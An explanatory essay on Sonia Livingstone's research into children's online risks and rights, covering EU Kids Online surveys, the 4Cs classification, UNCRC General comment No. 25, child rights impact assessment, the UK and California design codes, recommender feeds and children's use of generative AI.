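# Sonia Livingstone on children's rights, AI and the regulation of digital services

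## Livingstone's research and the difference between risk and harm

Sonia Livingstone is a British social psychologist and a professor in the media and communications department of the London School of Economics (LSE). She first studied how television viewers interpret soap operas and talk shows, then moved in the late 1990s to children's use of computers and later the internet. Her 2009 book *Children and the Internet* compared public hopes and fears about the technology with what children did with it at home and at school. LSE's *Sonia Livingstone* profile lists 23 books, advisory work for governments and international bodies, and a current seat on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. She also helped draft the UN statement on how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies to digital technology.

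Since 2023 Livingstone has directed the Digital Futures for Children centre, which LSE hosts and the 5Rights Foundation co-funds. 5Rights is a campaigning body that lobbies for laws on how companies treat children. According to its *California Age Appropriate Design Code* page, it was the sponsor of California's 2022 design law. Its founder, Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, chairs the centre. The foundation's *Digital Futures for Children centre* page describes the centre's work as supporting "an evidence base for advocacy". 5Rights also funded an earlier joint project, the Digital Futures Commission, with staff time and facilities from LSE and a contribution from LEGO.

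Techdirt's *Why Is A British Baroness Drafting California Censorship Laws?*, an article on an American technology blog, attacks 5Rights for its part in the California law. The complaint is about lobbying, not the centre's research, but the research still involves a plain conflict of interest. In 5Rights Foundation's *New 5Rights-LSE Research Centre to Shape Digital Futures for Children*, an account of the launch, Livingstone says the centre's first big commission was to map what companies had changed in response to regulation, and Kidron was an architect of some of that regulation. The funder's stake in the findings does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to look for supporting evidence elsewhere. The surveys that made Livingstone's name are older than the centre, and the European Commission paid for the early ones.

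### The surveys

EU Kids Online is a network of national research teams that ask children in many countries the same questions. It started in 2006, after what Livingstone, Mascheroni and Staksrud (2017) describe in *European research on children's internet use* as the heyday of moral panics and censorious policy. The network spent its first years collecting existing studies and clarifying concepts, then ran its own large survey in 2010.

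Livingstone, Haddon and colleagues (2011) report that survey in full in *Risks and safety on the internet*. Interviewers visited the homes of a random stratified sample of 25,142 internet users aged 9 to 16 in 25 countries and questioned each child and one parent. The children answered the sensitive questions on their own, so that neither parent nor interviewer would hear. Comparing the answers of children and parents showed that 40% of the parents whose child had seen sexual images online said that the child had not.

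Global Kids Online extends the model beyond Europe. Its researchers share a toolkit of questions and methods so that teams in countries with little research on the subject can run comparable surveys. By 2021, surveys had been run in 18 countries. In *The 4Cs*, Livingstone and Stoilova (2021) give a combined total for the two projects of 40,000 children in more than 35 countries.

### Counting encounters and counting injuries

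Livingstone (2013), in *Online risk, harm and vulnerability*, asks what such surveys measure, and answers with a comparison to road safety. The risk of a road accident is the probability that a child gets hurt, multiplied by how serious the injury is. Police and hospitals count the injured, so anyone can work out the risk. Online there are no accident figures. Researchers count the children who have seen pornography or received a cruel message, which is like counting the children who cross the road. Livingstone calls this quantity "the risk of the risk". For any one kind of encounter the relation is

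$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{encounter}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{encounter})$$

and the headline figure from a survey is usually the first factor alone. Anyone who reads it as the left-hand side overstates the harm, by a lot if the second factor is small.

Harm is the actual bad effect on the child. Livingstone divides it by type (physical, emotional, psychological or social), severity and duration. The surveys and most policy discussions use "risk" more loosely than its strict sense, to mean the encounter itself or a condition that makes harm more likely but not certain. A British government study, DCMS's *Qualitative research to investigate the impact of online harms on children*, avoids the double meaning by calling the encounter a hazard and using "risk" only for whatever changes the odds that the hazard causes harm. These terms are clearer, but the looser use of "risk" remains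 common.

In the 2010 survey, 14% of children had seen sexual images online in the past year. A third of those children said the images had bothered them, and half of that third felt fairly or very upset, which is about 2% of all children. Only 6% had received nasty or hurtful messages, but more than half of those recipients felt fairly or very upset, which is over 3% of all children. Exposure to sexual images was therefore much more common, but bullying upset more children. A government that set its priorities by exposure would put the two risks in the wrong order, at least by this measure of harm.

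The children most likely to encounter a risk are not always those most likely to be harmed by it, which supports the distinction between risk and harm. An LSE presentation on sexual messages lists older children and boys as more likely to see or receive them, but younger children and girls as more likely to be harmed when they do.

Slavtcheva-Petkova, Nash and Bulger (2014), in *Evidence on the extent of harms experienced by children*, also found that public debate often mixed up risk and harm and made little reference to evidence of actual harm.

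### Harm that a child does not notice

All of this depends on a limited measure of harm. The 2010 survey counted a child as bothered if something "made you feel uncomfortable, upset, or feel that you shouldn't have seen it". If a boy watched violent pornography for two years without being bothered, and came away with a warped idea of what a partner wants, the survey would classify him as having met a risk without harm. It would do the same for a girl who enjoyed the dieting accounts she followed and ate a little less each month.

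Livingstone concedes that children may be unable to judge the harm done to them, which can take years to show. In the 2010 survey, 21% of 11- to 16-year-olds had come across hateful, pro-anorexia, self-harm, drug-taking or suicide content, but interviewers did not have time to ask whether it had harmed them. Slow harm is especially plausible with this kind of content. The reassuring finding that many children were exposed to risks but few were upset comes from questions about sexual images, messages and meetings with strangers, so it should not be assumed to hold for dieting or self-harm content.

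The distinction between risk and harm still holds, but a finding that few children were upset does not show that few were harmed. Self-reports can also overstate harm, since children may give the same answer about a bad afternoon as about a lasting injury, and Livingstone adds that children build resilience partly by coping with some adversity. Better figures would require researchers to follow the same children for years and compare their answers with police or clinical records, which seldom note what part the internet played. Livingstone still supports measuring harm because, she argues, without measurement sceptics can dismiss all harm and moralists can assume that every encounter with risk does damage. She also accepts that governments may sometimes act as a precaution before the evidence is in.

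### The 4Cs

Unnoticed harm matters more when the company running a service is itself a source of risk, a case that the best-known classification of online risks had come to neglect. EU Kids Online proposed the original version in 2009, with three columns for the child's position (content, contact and conduct) and four rows for the nature of the risk (aggressive, sexual, values-related and commercial). Livingstone and Mariya Stoilova, an LSE colleague, revised it in 2021 for CO:RE, an EU-funded project that gathers research on children online.

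| Category | The child's position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The child sees or seeks out potentially harmful material | Gory videos |
| Contact | An adult starts a potentially harmful interaction with the child | Sexual grooming |
| Conduct | The child witnesses, joins in or suffers potentially harmful behaviour, usually among peers | Bullying |
| Contract | The child is party to a contract or commercial arrangement that may exploit them | Terms of service that let a company profile a child who has never read them |

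The commercial row of the old table already included embedded marketing and misuse of personal data. But Livingstone and Stoilova found that most organisations using the table quoted its three columns and left out the rows, so commercial risks were overlooked just as the trade in children's data was growing. They therefore added a fourth column, which they called "contract" rather than "commercial" or "consumer" because schools and public bodies also sign children up to services, and the agreement may be with the school or the parent rather than the child. In October 2020 they consulted 125 people who work in child online protection in more than 20 countries, and the wider term had broad support. The revised table keeps the aggressive, sexual and values-related rows, and adds risks to privacy, health and fair treatment that cut across all four columns.

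Other organisations have adopted the 4Cs, but some replace the word "contract". On its *News* page, EU Kids Online welcomes the European Commission's use of the 4Cs in its guidelines on protecting minors. The OECD uses "consumer", and Govender (2026) notes in *The 4 Cs of online safety* that the statutory guidance for schools in England uses "commerce". A teacher looking for "commerce" risks may think of gambling and scams and overlook the contract the school has signed with a homework app.

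The 4Cs classify risks but don't measure how often each one leads to harm. Livingstone and Stoilova object when policymakers list "harmful content" and "harmful contact" as if encountering a risk were the same as being harmed, because most safety work takes place between the encounter and any harm. Asking children whether something upset them works least well for contract risks, the fourth category, because a child whose data a company has sold on will usually feel nothing.

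### The 2026 figures and the question of cause

The newest comparative survey is by EU Kids Online (2026). Elisabeth Staksrud of the University of Oslo led it, and Livingstone is one of its seven authors. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the network surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries. Of these children, 40% had come across violent or gory pictures, 39% had seen material on how to become very thin, and 37% had seen material about self-harm. *Hate speech, loss of control over AI and privacy*, a newspaper report on the findings in Il Sole 24 Ore, adds a figure of 25% for content about suicide. Three in ten children saw hateful messages at least monthly, ranging from 15% in Ireland to 40% in Serbia.

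Most of the children now use AI tools regularly. They handle the technical side and online communication fairly well, but are weaker at judging information, creating content and understanding how algorithms shape what they see. Skills are also unequal. In Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, 50% of boys and 38% of girls said they could check whether something online was true.

Livingstone distinguishes exposure to risk from harm, so the exposure figures are not counts of harm. But the share of children who had been bothered or upset by something online in the past month also rose, from 7% in the network's 2020 report to 23%, and the share who feel safe online fell from 65% to 48%. The two waves are not fully comparable, because France and Germany took part only in the earlier one and the youngest children are now 10 instead of 9. The share bothered or upset was 12% in 2010, when the question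 was different, so the three waves do not form a smooth trend. Children may also have become more willing to call an experience upsetting. Even so, it would take a large artefact to triple the number, and anyone who cites the low 2010 figures for upset as reassurance has to take the increase into account.

The 2010 and 2026 surveys cannot show what caused the rise because both are cross-sectional. Each child answered once, and every wave drew a new sample. If the children who see self-harm content are also more distressed, the content may have distressed them, they may have looked for it because they were already distressed, or trouble at home may have caused both. Researchers cannot tell which from one interview per child. A child in a low mood may also remember more bad encounters and rate them as worse, which would create a correlation between reported exposure and upset even if neither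 caused the other.

EU Kids Online's *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media*, which draws on the same fieldwork, states that its findings do not establish whether social media causes harm or whether vulnerable children are more likely to seek out certain content. Studies that follow the same children over time are better at showing the order of events. LSE lists one such study of children aged 12 to 17, ySKILLS, among Livingstone's projects.

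### Opportunities, risks and parents

Livingstone and her LSE colleague Ellen Helsper reported in 2010 that children who take up more of the internet's opportunities also encounter more of its risks, and that children with more digital skills tend to encounter more of both. Often the opportunity and the risk are the same act, as when a child makes a new friend online by talking to a stranger. In the 2010 survey, 30% of children had been in touch with someone they had never met in person and 9% had gone on to meet an online contact offline, but only 1% had been to a meeting that bothered them. The results varied considerably with age. Among the 9- and 10-year-olds who went to such a meeting, 31% were unhappy about what happened.

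Some of this correlation presumably arises because children who spend more hours online encounter more of everything. It means that a parent who cuts use will tend to cut the good with the bad, but not that each benefit comes with a fixed amount of risk. Livingstone returns to her comparison with roads: society lets children cross the road but not run across the motorway, and car designers and town planners share the work of keeping them safe with parents and teachers.

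The evidence on parents is consistent with this. In *Maximizing Opportunities and Minimizing Risks for Children Online* (2017), Livingstone and a European team surveyed 6,400 parents of 6- to 14-year-olds in eight countries and found two broad strategies. Restrictive mediation, which limits or bans online activities, was associated with fewer risks and fewer opportunities. Enabling mediation, which combines encouragement and conversation with safety measures, was associated with more of both. Parents tended to favour restriction when they or their child had weaker digital skills. Here too, causation could run the other way, since a parent may restrict a child who is still learning to use the internet, or start talking because the child already does a great deal online.

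*Parenting for a Digital Future* (2020), which Livingstone wrote with Alicia Blum-Ross, draws on interviews with London families and a national survey of British parents. It suggests that parents' strategies are less settled. Some parents embrace technology as a help to family life or a route to a good job, others resist it, and many try to balance by weighing one use against another. These are approaches rather than types of parent, so the same mother can pay for a coding club and ban phones at dinner. Both decisions involve guessing about a future that nobody can predict.

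Parents' habits have changed since then. Half of the children in the 2026 survey say their parents talk to them about what they do online, down from 66% in 2020, and EU Kids Online finds that parents rely more on technical controls. In 2010 only 28% of parents blocked or filtered websites. A filter can make a parent willing to allow a new app, but it can also replace conversation, and a parent who stops asking will know less about what has gone wrong. Even in 2010, 56% of the parents whose child had received hurtful messages online said it had not happened. Livingstone and colleagues concluded at the time that as children's internet use became more personal and harder for parents and teachers to guide, more of the responsibility would fall on the industry.

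## Children's rights as a standard for digital design

If companies are to take more of the responsibility, they need to know what they owe children. Livingstone bases her answer on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC), a 1989 treaty that covers everyone under 18. Every UN member state except the United States has ratified it. Because the treaty predates social media, much of Livingstone's work over the past decade has explored what it means for apps and websites.

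Researchers commonly sort the rights in the UNCRC into three groups. Protection covers freedom from violence, abuse and exploitation. Provision covers what a child needs to develop, such as schooling, health care and time to play. Participation covers expression, access to information, meeting other people and having a say in decisions that affect the child.

Article 3 requires the child's best interests to be "a primary consideration" in actions concerning children. Other considerations can also count, but a ministry or company cannot treat children as an afterthought. The treaty also refers to children's "evolving capacities", meaning that children gain competence gradually and unevenly, so adults should hand over decisions as a child becomes able to make them. A 7-year-old and a 16-year-old have the same right to privacy, but the 16-year-old should make many more decisions about it alone.

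A rights standard is more demanding than a safety standard. A company can make its service safe by removing a feature or excluding children, but under a rights standard it has to justify what those children lose. A school filter that blocks pages about puberty along with pornography may meet a safety standard while still denying children access to information. Rights are also harder to turn into instructions. *Playful by Design*, a paper on the work of the Digital Futures Commission, concedes that it seems easier to tell designers what to avoid than what to aim for.

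### One in three users

Livingstone, Carr and Byrne (2015), in *One in Three*, applied this standard to internet governance, the bodies and meetings that set the internet's technical and policy rules. They argued that these bodies gave children's rights little thought and, when they did discuss children, treated them as potential victims and overlooked their rights to provision and participation.

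The "one in three" in the title is an estimate of the share of internet users who are under 18, not a head count. Under-18s made up about 30% of the world's population in 2015, so the figure is roughly what one would get by assuming that children go online at the same rate as adults. Livingstone gives a similar proportion in her summary for LSE, where 300 million of the next billion people to come online would be children. The assumption could make the estimate too high, because few babies use the internet, or too low, because the countries where use was growing fastest had young populations. The argument would work equally well with one in four. 5Rights Foundation was still quoting "one in three" in 2026.

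The authors criticize "age-blind" governance, in which rules refer to a generic user who is in practice an adult. Such a user can read the terms of service, agree to them and complain if the company breaks them. A 10-year-old can do little of this, so a rule that treats both alike protects the child less. But a service that treats children differently has to know or guess which of its users are children, and this creates problems for design codes.

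The pattern has not changed much in ten years. Sylwander (2026), in *Mapping the global impact of UNCRC General comment No. 25*, cites an analysis of digital policies worldwide, which found that policies mentioning children rarely considered them outside education and online safety.

### How General comment No. 25 was made

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors how states apply the treaty. It also publishes "general comments" that interpret the treaty on particular subjects. Its *General comment No. 25* (2021) deals with the digital environment.

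Accounts of Livingstone's part in it differ. Millwood Hargrave, in *Children's rights in the digital age*, introduces her as the leader of the drafting group. Livingstone described her role more modestly while the work was under way. By her account, Kidron and 5Rights led a team supporting the Committee, and its members included her, Amanda Third of Western Sydney University, the children's rights consultant Gerison Lansdown and Jutta Croll of a German digital foundation. She was therefore a senior member of the team that drafted the text, but the Committee adopted it and is its author.

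Livingstone told Millwood Hargrave that general comments have no budget of their own and depend on outside money, and that 5Rights helped the team to consult children and others. 5Rights, a campaigning organisation, therefore helped to produce the standard that it now cites to legislators, though the process was open to others too. According to 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC General Comment on children's rights in the digital environment*, over fifty experts met the Committee in London in October 2019, and an online consultation on the first draft was to follow.

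The team also held 69 workshops with children, which the Committee says involved 709 children in 28 countries. Third had results from 571 of them by the London meeting. Children were enthusiastic about technology and wanted adults to consult them. Many thought governments should regulate how companies get and use children's personal data. Workshops like these can reveal concerns that adults had missed, but they can't show how common each concern is. Livingstone, Third and Lansdown (2024), in *Children vs adults*, record that the drafting exposed tensions between protection and participation, and over age and best interests.

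The finished text addresses governments and applies to companies through them. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants states to make companies respect children's rights and provide remedies (paragraphs 35 to 39). States should require companies to carry out and publish child rights impact assessments (paragraph 38), and should assess their own laws and budgets in the same way (paragraph 23). In its most categorical recommendation, the Committee calls on states to outlaw commercial profiling and targeting of anyone under 18 (paragraph 42).

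The Committee warns that automated filtering, profiling and decision-making can discriminate when they rely on biased or unfairly obtained data (paragraph 10). It says recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what each user sees, should not put paid content ahead of children's own choices (paragraph 53). Automated processes should not manipulate children's opinions (paragraph 61) or be used "to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions" (paragraph 62). Read literally, paragraph 62 would prohibit a language app from reminding a child to practise, so a regulator would have to narrow it before enforcing it.

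The UNCRC binds the states that have ratified it. A general comment is not legally binding, as Sylwander states, although courts, regulators and legislators give it weight. The article by Millwood Hargrave overstates the status of general comments by calling them binding. A company that ignores paragraph 42 breaks the law only if its own country has turned that paragraph into a rule. Brazil has gone furthest towards doing so. Its 2025 digital statute for children refers to the general comment, limits profiling and targeted advertising, and includes impact assessments.

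Sylwander's study lists many successes, as one might expect of 5Rights-funded work from Livingstone's centre. It also reports that some governments accept the general comment in speeches but resist it once it implies enforceable duties for companies.

### Turning rights into design decisions

Product teams may find a treaty hard to apply directly. The Digital Futures Commission's *Child Rights by Design* (2023), which Livingstone wrote with the researcher Kruakae Pothong, therefore condenses the UNCRC and the general comment into 11 principles.

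| Principle | What a design team should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Equity and diversity | Treat all children fairly and provide for different needs |
| 2. Best interests | Make children's best interests part of product development |
| 3. Consultation | Listen to children while designing |
| 4. Age appropriate | Suit the product to children's ages and consider age assurance |
| 5. Responsible | Obey the law, offer remedies and carry out an impact assessment |
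| 6. Participation | Make room for expression and access to information |
| 7. Privacy | Build in privacy and data protection |
| 8. Safety | Build in safety |
| 9. Wellbeing | Improve children's health and wellbeing and avoid damaging it |
| 10. Development | Support learning, play and belonging |
| 11. Agency | Support children's own decisions and avoid exploitative features |

Safety is one of the eleven principles. The principles are prompts without thresholds, so a team could agree with all of them and still not know whether to ship a feature. The team is supposed to settle that through the child rights impact assessment in principle 5.

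In *Child Rights Impact Assessment*, Mukherjee, Pothong and Livingstone (2021) trace the idea to a "child impact statement" that the legal scholar Michael Freeman proposed in 1987. Governments were the first to use it, to test laws and budgets. The paper describes eight typical steps. To illustrate them, suppose a video-sharing app is considering whether to make the accounts of 13-year-olds private by default, so that only followers the child has approved can see posts or send messages.

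1. **Core questions.** The team writes questions that cover the whole of a child's life and rights. Who can find this child? Whom can the child reach?
2. **Screening.** A quick check decides whether the proposal needs a full assessment. This one changes the visibility of every 13-year-old on the app, so it does.
3. **Scoping.** The team finds out what information the company already has, such as reports of unwanted messages, and which departments hold it.
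4. **Evidence and consultation.** The team gathers data and asks children, including those with the most to lose: a young musician looking for an audience, or a gay teenager in a small town who knows nobody else like him.
5. **Impact assessment.** The team predicts the good and bad effects on each right.
6. **Mitigation.** It looks for changes or alternatives that would reduce the bad effects, and makes a recommendation to whoever decides.
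7. **Monitoring.** It sets out how the company will check the results, for instance by counting how many children switch to public and whether unwanted contact falls.
8. **Publication.** The company publishes a report with a summary that children can understand.

The rights conflict in the fifth and sixth steps. The child has more privacy because strangers can no longer browse or copy the videos, and more protection from sexual exploitation because offenders lose an easy way to make contact. But the smaller audience limits freedom of expression, which includes imparting ideas to others. It also limits freedom of association and the child-led campaigning that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child singles out as a benefit of public visibility (paragraph 66). The smaller audience may also help expression, since a child who knows that only friends are watching may post more freely.

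The general comment sets conditions for restricting one right to protect another. Restrictions on expression must be lawful, necessary and proportionate (paragraph 59), and privacy measures must not arbitrarily limit other rights (paragraph 74). The team therefore has to ask whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. Blocking messages from strangers might remove most of the danger of grooming while leaving the videos public, but strangers could still copy the videos, which is an argument for the private setting.

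The effect on the child then depends mostly on whether the child can change the setting. A compulsory lock would deprive the musician of the whole audience, while a default would take only a few taps to change. The principle of evolving capacities supports letting a 13-year-old decide after a plain explanation, perhaps one video at a time. Requiring a parent's permission would be risky for the gay teenager if his parents are hostile, and the Committee recognises that a child may need privacy from a parent who is a threat (paragraph 77). The reasonable result is therefore a private default that the child can change, with messages from unknown adults still blocked. However, people tend to leave defaults alone, so some children who would benefit from an audience will never look for the setting. The monitoring in step seven should test for this.

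Few companies work this way. For *Child rights impact assessment*, Livingstone and Pothong (2025) reviewed company practice and interviewed designers and developers. They found the best practice where governments had introduced data protection rules, and among telecoms companies that UNICEF and others had lobbied. Elsewhere they found many barriers, and companies that used the method used only parts of it. For *Global developers' insights into Child Rights by Design*, Pothong and Livingstone (2025) interviewed developers, mainly in the global South, and concluded that children's needs and rights are rarely a business priority. UNICEF now offers companies a free toolbox with a spreadsheet that guides them through an assessment, but cost is only part of the problem, because the company that profits from public accounts also judges whether they should be private. Publishing the assessment would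 let outsiders check the reasoning, but companies have little reason to publish unless a law makes them.

### Which right should prevail?

The private account was a fairly easy case because a child can reverse a default. Critics of the UNCRC object that a long, unranked list of rights doesn't resolve the hard cases, and lets adults justify whatever they already wanted by invoking best interests. Encryption is a good example from the general comment, because it protects children's messages from spying but also hides child abuse images from investigators. In paragraph 70 the Committee tells states to consider "appropriate measures" for detecting abuse, but says that legality, necessity and proportionality must strictly limit these. A government that wants to scan private messages and a campaigner who opposes scanning could both quote this paragraph.

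Livingstone and O'Neill (2014) already acknowledged this conflict in *Children's rights online*, where they wrote that policymakers need to resolve the potential clash between protection on one side and provision and participation on the other. The usual reply is that a set procedure can resolve such conflicts. 5Rights Foundation's *Best Interests*, a page of guidance for designers, cites an earlier general comment, No. 14, which prescribes steps for doing so through consultation, evidence, transparency and review. Courts handle clashes between adults' rights in the same way, and having to balance free speech against privacy does not make either right meaningless.

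But product teams lack the precedents and appeals that courts have. In *The evolving digital landscape and best interests of the child*, written for UNICEF, Özkul and Vosloo (2026) note that the best interests principle appears in more and more policies with little guidance on how to apply it. The eight-step procedure does rule out decisions that are made without asking any children or that consider only safety. Still, two honest teams could follow all eight steps and disagree about scanning messages. A company using a safety standard faces the same choice, but it never has to write down what children lose.

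### Children's data and the Age Appropriate Design Code

Governments have done more to turn the standard into law for privacy than for any other area, and Livingstone's research helps explain why children can't manage their privacy alone. In *Children's Data and Privacy Online* (2019), Livingstone, Stoilova and Rishita Nandagiri distinguish the data children knowingly give, such as a name or a photo, from the traces they leave by using a service and from what companies infer by analysing both. They also distinguish three types of privacy, which concern a child's relationships with other people, with institutions such as schools, and with businesses.

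Children are good at the first of these but much less good at dealing with businesses. In group discussions with the same researchers, 11- to 16-year-olds had many tactics for hiding things from parents or classmates, but they tended to think of companies, too, as people who might or might not be nosy. This is a poor guide to profiling, because a girl who can delete an embarrassing photo has no way to delete a company's guess about her mood if she doesn't know it exists. One child in the UN consultation wanted to know "what really happens with my data". Better digital skills would help children ask that question, but they would still need the company to answer it.

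The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code puts the duty on the company. Kidron won the amendment to the Data Protection Act 2018 that required it, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, wrote it. It has 15 standards and applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, whether or not the company meant them for children. The first standard makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, in the language of the UNCRC. Others require companies to:

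- assess the risks to children before processing their data
- set privacy to high by default, unless there is a compelling reason not to
- collect only the data the service needs
- switch off location tracking and profiling by default, again with exceptions for compelling reasons
- avoid "nudges" that lead children to weaken their privacy settings

The regulator and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has broken data protection law, although failing a standard is not an offence in itself. Fines for breaking the law can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

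The code is narrower than the rights standard and in places weaker. It allows a child to switch profiling on, whereas the Committee wants a ban on commercial profiling of children of any age. Because the code is data protection law, it can stop a company from misusing a child's information but cannot require anyone to build good digital spaces for play.

### The California challenge

California passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022, with penalties of up to $7,500 per child for each intentional violation. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the act took effect. NetChoice calls the act a "Speech Code" that makes websites try to determine their users' ages. Its case rests on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference and has no close British equivalent.

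A federal district court blocked the whole act in 2023. The following year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted most of the block but kept it on the impact assessment, which would have required companies to identify and reduce children's exposure to harmful material. The ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, welcomed that ruling in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, arguing that the state had deputised private companies to censor "harmful content". It accepted that privacy rules often survive in court if they do not depend on content.

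The district court blocked the whole act again in 2025. On 12 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on the act as a whole and on its age estimation rule, because NetChoice had not shown that these were unconstitutional across most of the situations they cover (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). It kept the block on the limits on data use and on "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users), because the wording was too vague for companies to know what it forbade. The impact assessment also remains blocked. The case then went back to the district court. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that most of the rules on protective default settings are no longer blocked, but that California agreed to delay enforcement during an earlier round of the case and the act may stay unenforceable for some time.

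The speech objection is therefore strong against the parts of a design code that require companies to predict which videos will harm a child, since this gives them a reason to remove lawful ones. It is much weaker against a rule that they keep a 13-year-old's location private, because they can follow it without judging any content. The impact assessment fared worst in California, which is a setback for Livingstone's approach, although a version that examined only data practices might do better.

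The worry about age checks is harder to dismiss. The act does not require them, since a business may instead give every user the protections meant for children, but many businesses will prefer to estimate ages because adults' data is worth money. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child lists mandatory identity verification among the practices that may interfere with children's privacy (paragraph 68), so an age check would need its own assessment of what children gain and lose.

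The vagueness ruling, which covered terms including the "best interests of children", also gives the complaint about unranked rights some practical importance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replies in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that California could easily delete the phrase, because it appears only in exceptions to the rules, and that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid the vague terms. Deleting it would make the California rules clearer and stricter, since a company could no longer defend a use of data by arguing that it was good for children.

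## Feeds, generative AI and companion chatbots in children's lives

The feed is where children most often meet the results of data collection. Social media companies build it with recommender systems. According to *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*, a review of policy recommendations, recent changes to these systems have moved posts from friends and family down the feed to make room for posts the software picks. A typical system estimates how likely the user is to finish, like or share each available video, then combines the estimates into a score:

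$$\text{score}(u,v) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u, v)$$

$P(a \mid u, v)$ is the estimated chance that user $u$ takes action $a$ on video $v$, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives to that action. The videos with the highest scores appear first, and the user's reactions go into the next round of estimates.

The formula has no term for how the user feels. Suppose a 13-year-old finishes nine out of ten dieting videos and five out of ten baking videos. A feed that ranks by completed views will put dieting first, whether she enjoyed those videos or watched them because she was anxious about her body. If she later tries to recover from an eating disorder, her viewing history still counts towards the score, so the feed can keep showing her videos she wants to avoid. Companies can reduce this effect by limiting certain topics or by giving weight to what users say they want to see.

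### What young people say about their feeds

Livingstone, Stoilova and colleagues (2022), in *Young people experiencing internet-related mental health difficulties*, looked for the loop among those it might hurt most. As part of the ySKILLS project, they interviewed 62 people aged 12 to 22 in Norway and the UK, most of them between 16 and 19. Everyone in the Norwegian group had a psychiatric diagnosis. Clinics and a user group passed on the invitations in Norway, and charities did so in the UK. The interviews lasted 45 to 105 minutes, and mental health professionals either conducted them or were close by. Participants described a difficult experience online, how they had handled it and what they had learned.

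Most were skilled users. They kept separate accounts for different audiences, muted words and watched cheerful videos to change what the feed offered, but upsetting material often came back. After one girl took an interest in baking at 12, TikTok began recommending dieting and fitness videos, which gradually became more extreme. She started counting calories with an app she found through the feed, and it took her a long time to see how the videos had affected her eating. A 19-year-old with a history of self-harm had come across suicide and self-harm posts that shared a hashtag with a band she liked. They scared her at first, but she soon got used to them, partly because nobody else seemed to object.

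The researchers compare such algorithms to a "distorting mirror" that magnifies whatever is already troubling the user. They also found that skill could lead to more risk. A 17-year-old who knew how people pass banned videos from one app to another had seen things most adults never will. Most participants had not asked an adult for help, often out of shame, and a 14-year-old boy said of unwanted videos that "it's your own fault really". Some found it hard to leave the apps because they had met their closest friends there.

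These interviews cannot show how common such spirals are, or whether the feeds caused anyone's illness. The study had no comparison group. The team recruited people who had already had trouble but, for ethical reasons, avoided those in acute difficulty. Three-quarters of the participants were girls. The baking story is one girl's recollection, and without a log of what she watched and searched for, nobody can tell how much the feed's recommendations, rather than her own choices, determined what she saw.

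A later study, *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, looked more directly at the feeds. Its 27 participants, aged 14 to 19, supplied screenshots of their TikTok or Instagram recommendations before being interviewed. Many understood the algorithms well but felt unable to change what the platforms kept recommending, according to the University of Bristol's policy summary, *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*. Other researchers use simulated accounts because they have no access to the real code, as a speaker explained in Oxford CCAI's *Roundtable at 5Rights IGF Panel*. These accounts show how a feed responds to a scripted child. The companies hold the records that could connect those responses with what real children remember in interviews.

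### From media literacy to knowledge of algorithms

In 2004 Livingstone defined media literacy as the ability to access, analyse, evaluate and create messages in a variety of forms. This definition works well for a newspaper, because every pupil in a class can analyse the same front page and the teacher can bring in a rival paper for comparison.

Social media requires children to interpret a site's features and other people's behaviour as well as the message. Livingstone (2014), in *Developing social media literacy*, drew on interviews and focus groups in several countries to examine how children learn what is risky on social network sites. By 2022 the ySKILLS team was using four groups of skills (technical, informational, communicative and creative), each with a practical side and a critical one. For example, knowing how to mute a word is a practical skill, while understanding why the company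 built the feed as it did is a critical one. The young people in the interviews added knowledge of their own, such as how to recognise a "callous algorithm" and steer it towards other content.

But a class cannot analyse a feed as it would a front page, because each pupil has a different one and the company keeps its ranking rules secret and can change them overnight. A girl who wonders why she is seeing diet videos has little to go on except the videos. Livingstone, Jessen and colleagues (2026), in *Can platform literacy protect vulnerable young people against the risky affordances*, return to the same interviews and trace the young people's encounters with extreme risk to personalisation and the promotion of viral content, both of which the platforms control. The 2022 report had already concluded that digital skills are not enough when a service's design works against its users' wellbeing.

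The argument is a strong case against relying on literacy alone, but a weaker one against teaching it. One 18-year-old had worked out that spending longer on videos that made her feel better would bring her more of them. The interviews did not compare skilled users with similar but less skilled ones, who may have fared worse. A trial could settle part of this by teaching some teenagers to retrain their feeds, then comparing what they and untaught teenagers saw over the next few months. Even if the lessons worked, they would protect only the children who received them and remembered them when they felt bad, whereas a change to the ranking would reach everyone.

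### Generative AI, from Nairobi to Snapchat

Livingstone sees a similar gap with generative AI. Her blog post *AI literacy in an unequal world* describes children as fast adopters who often do not understand how the systems work. The post draws on RIGHTS.AI, a project on children in countries that research on this subject has tended to neglect.

*Children's rights in the age of generative AI* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Atabey, 2025) brings together findings from Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand. Between January and March 2025, researchers interviewed 15 users of generative AI aged 13 to 17 in each country, with a balance of ages, genders, social backgrounds and tools (Digital Futures for Children, project page). They used AI for homework, writing, entertainment and emotional support, usually without supervision. Most had free versions, which LSE's *Children and young people across the world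 call for safer, fairer AI* (2025) links to weaker safeguards and extensive data collection. The children complained of wrong answers and bias, and asked for better privacy controls and better support for their languages.

Answers to prompts in Thai were often worse than answers in English. A safety test could miss this gap, since a poor explanation of photosynthesis is not dangerous, but Kruakae Pothong, who led the Thai study, argues that the gap undermines children's rights to education and to equal treatment.

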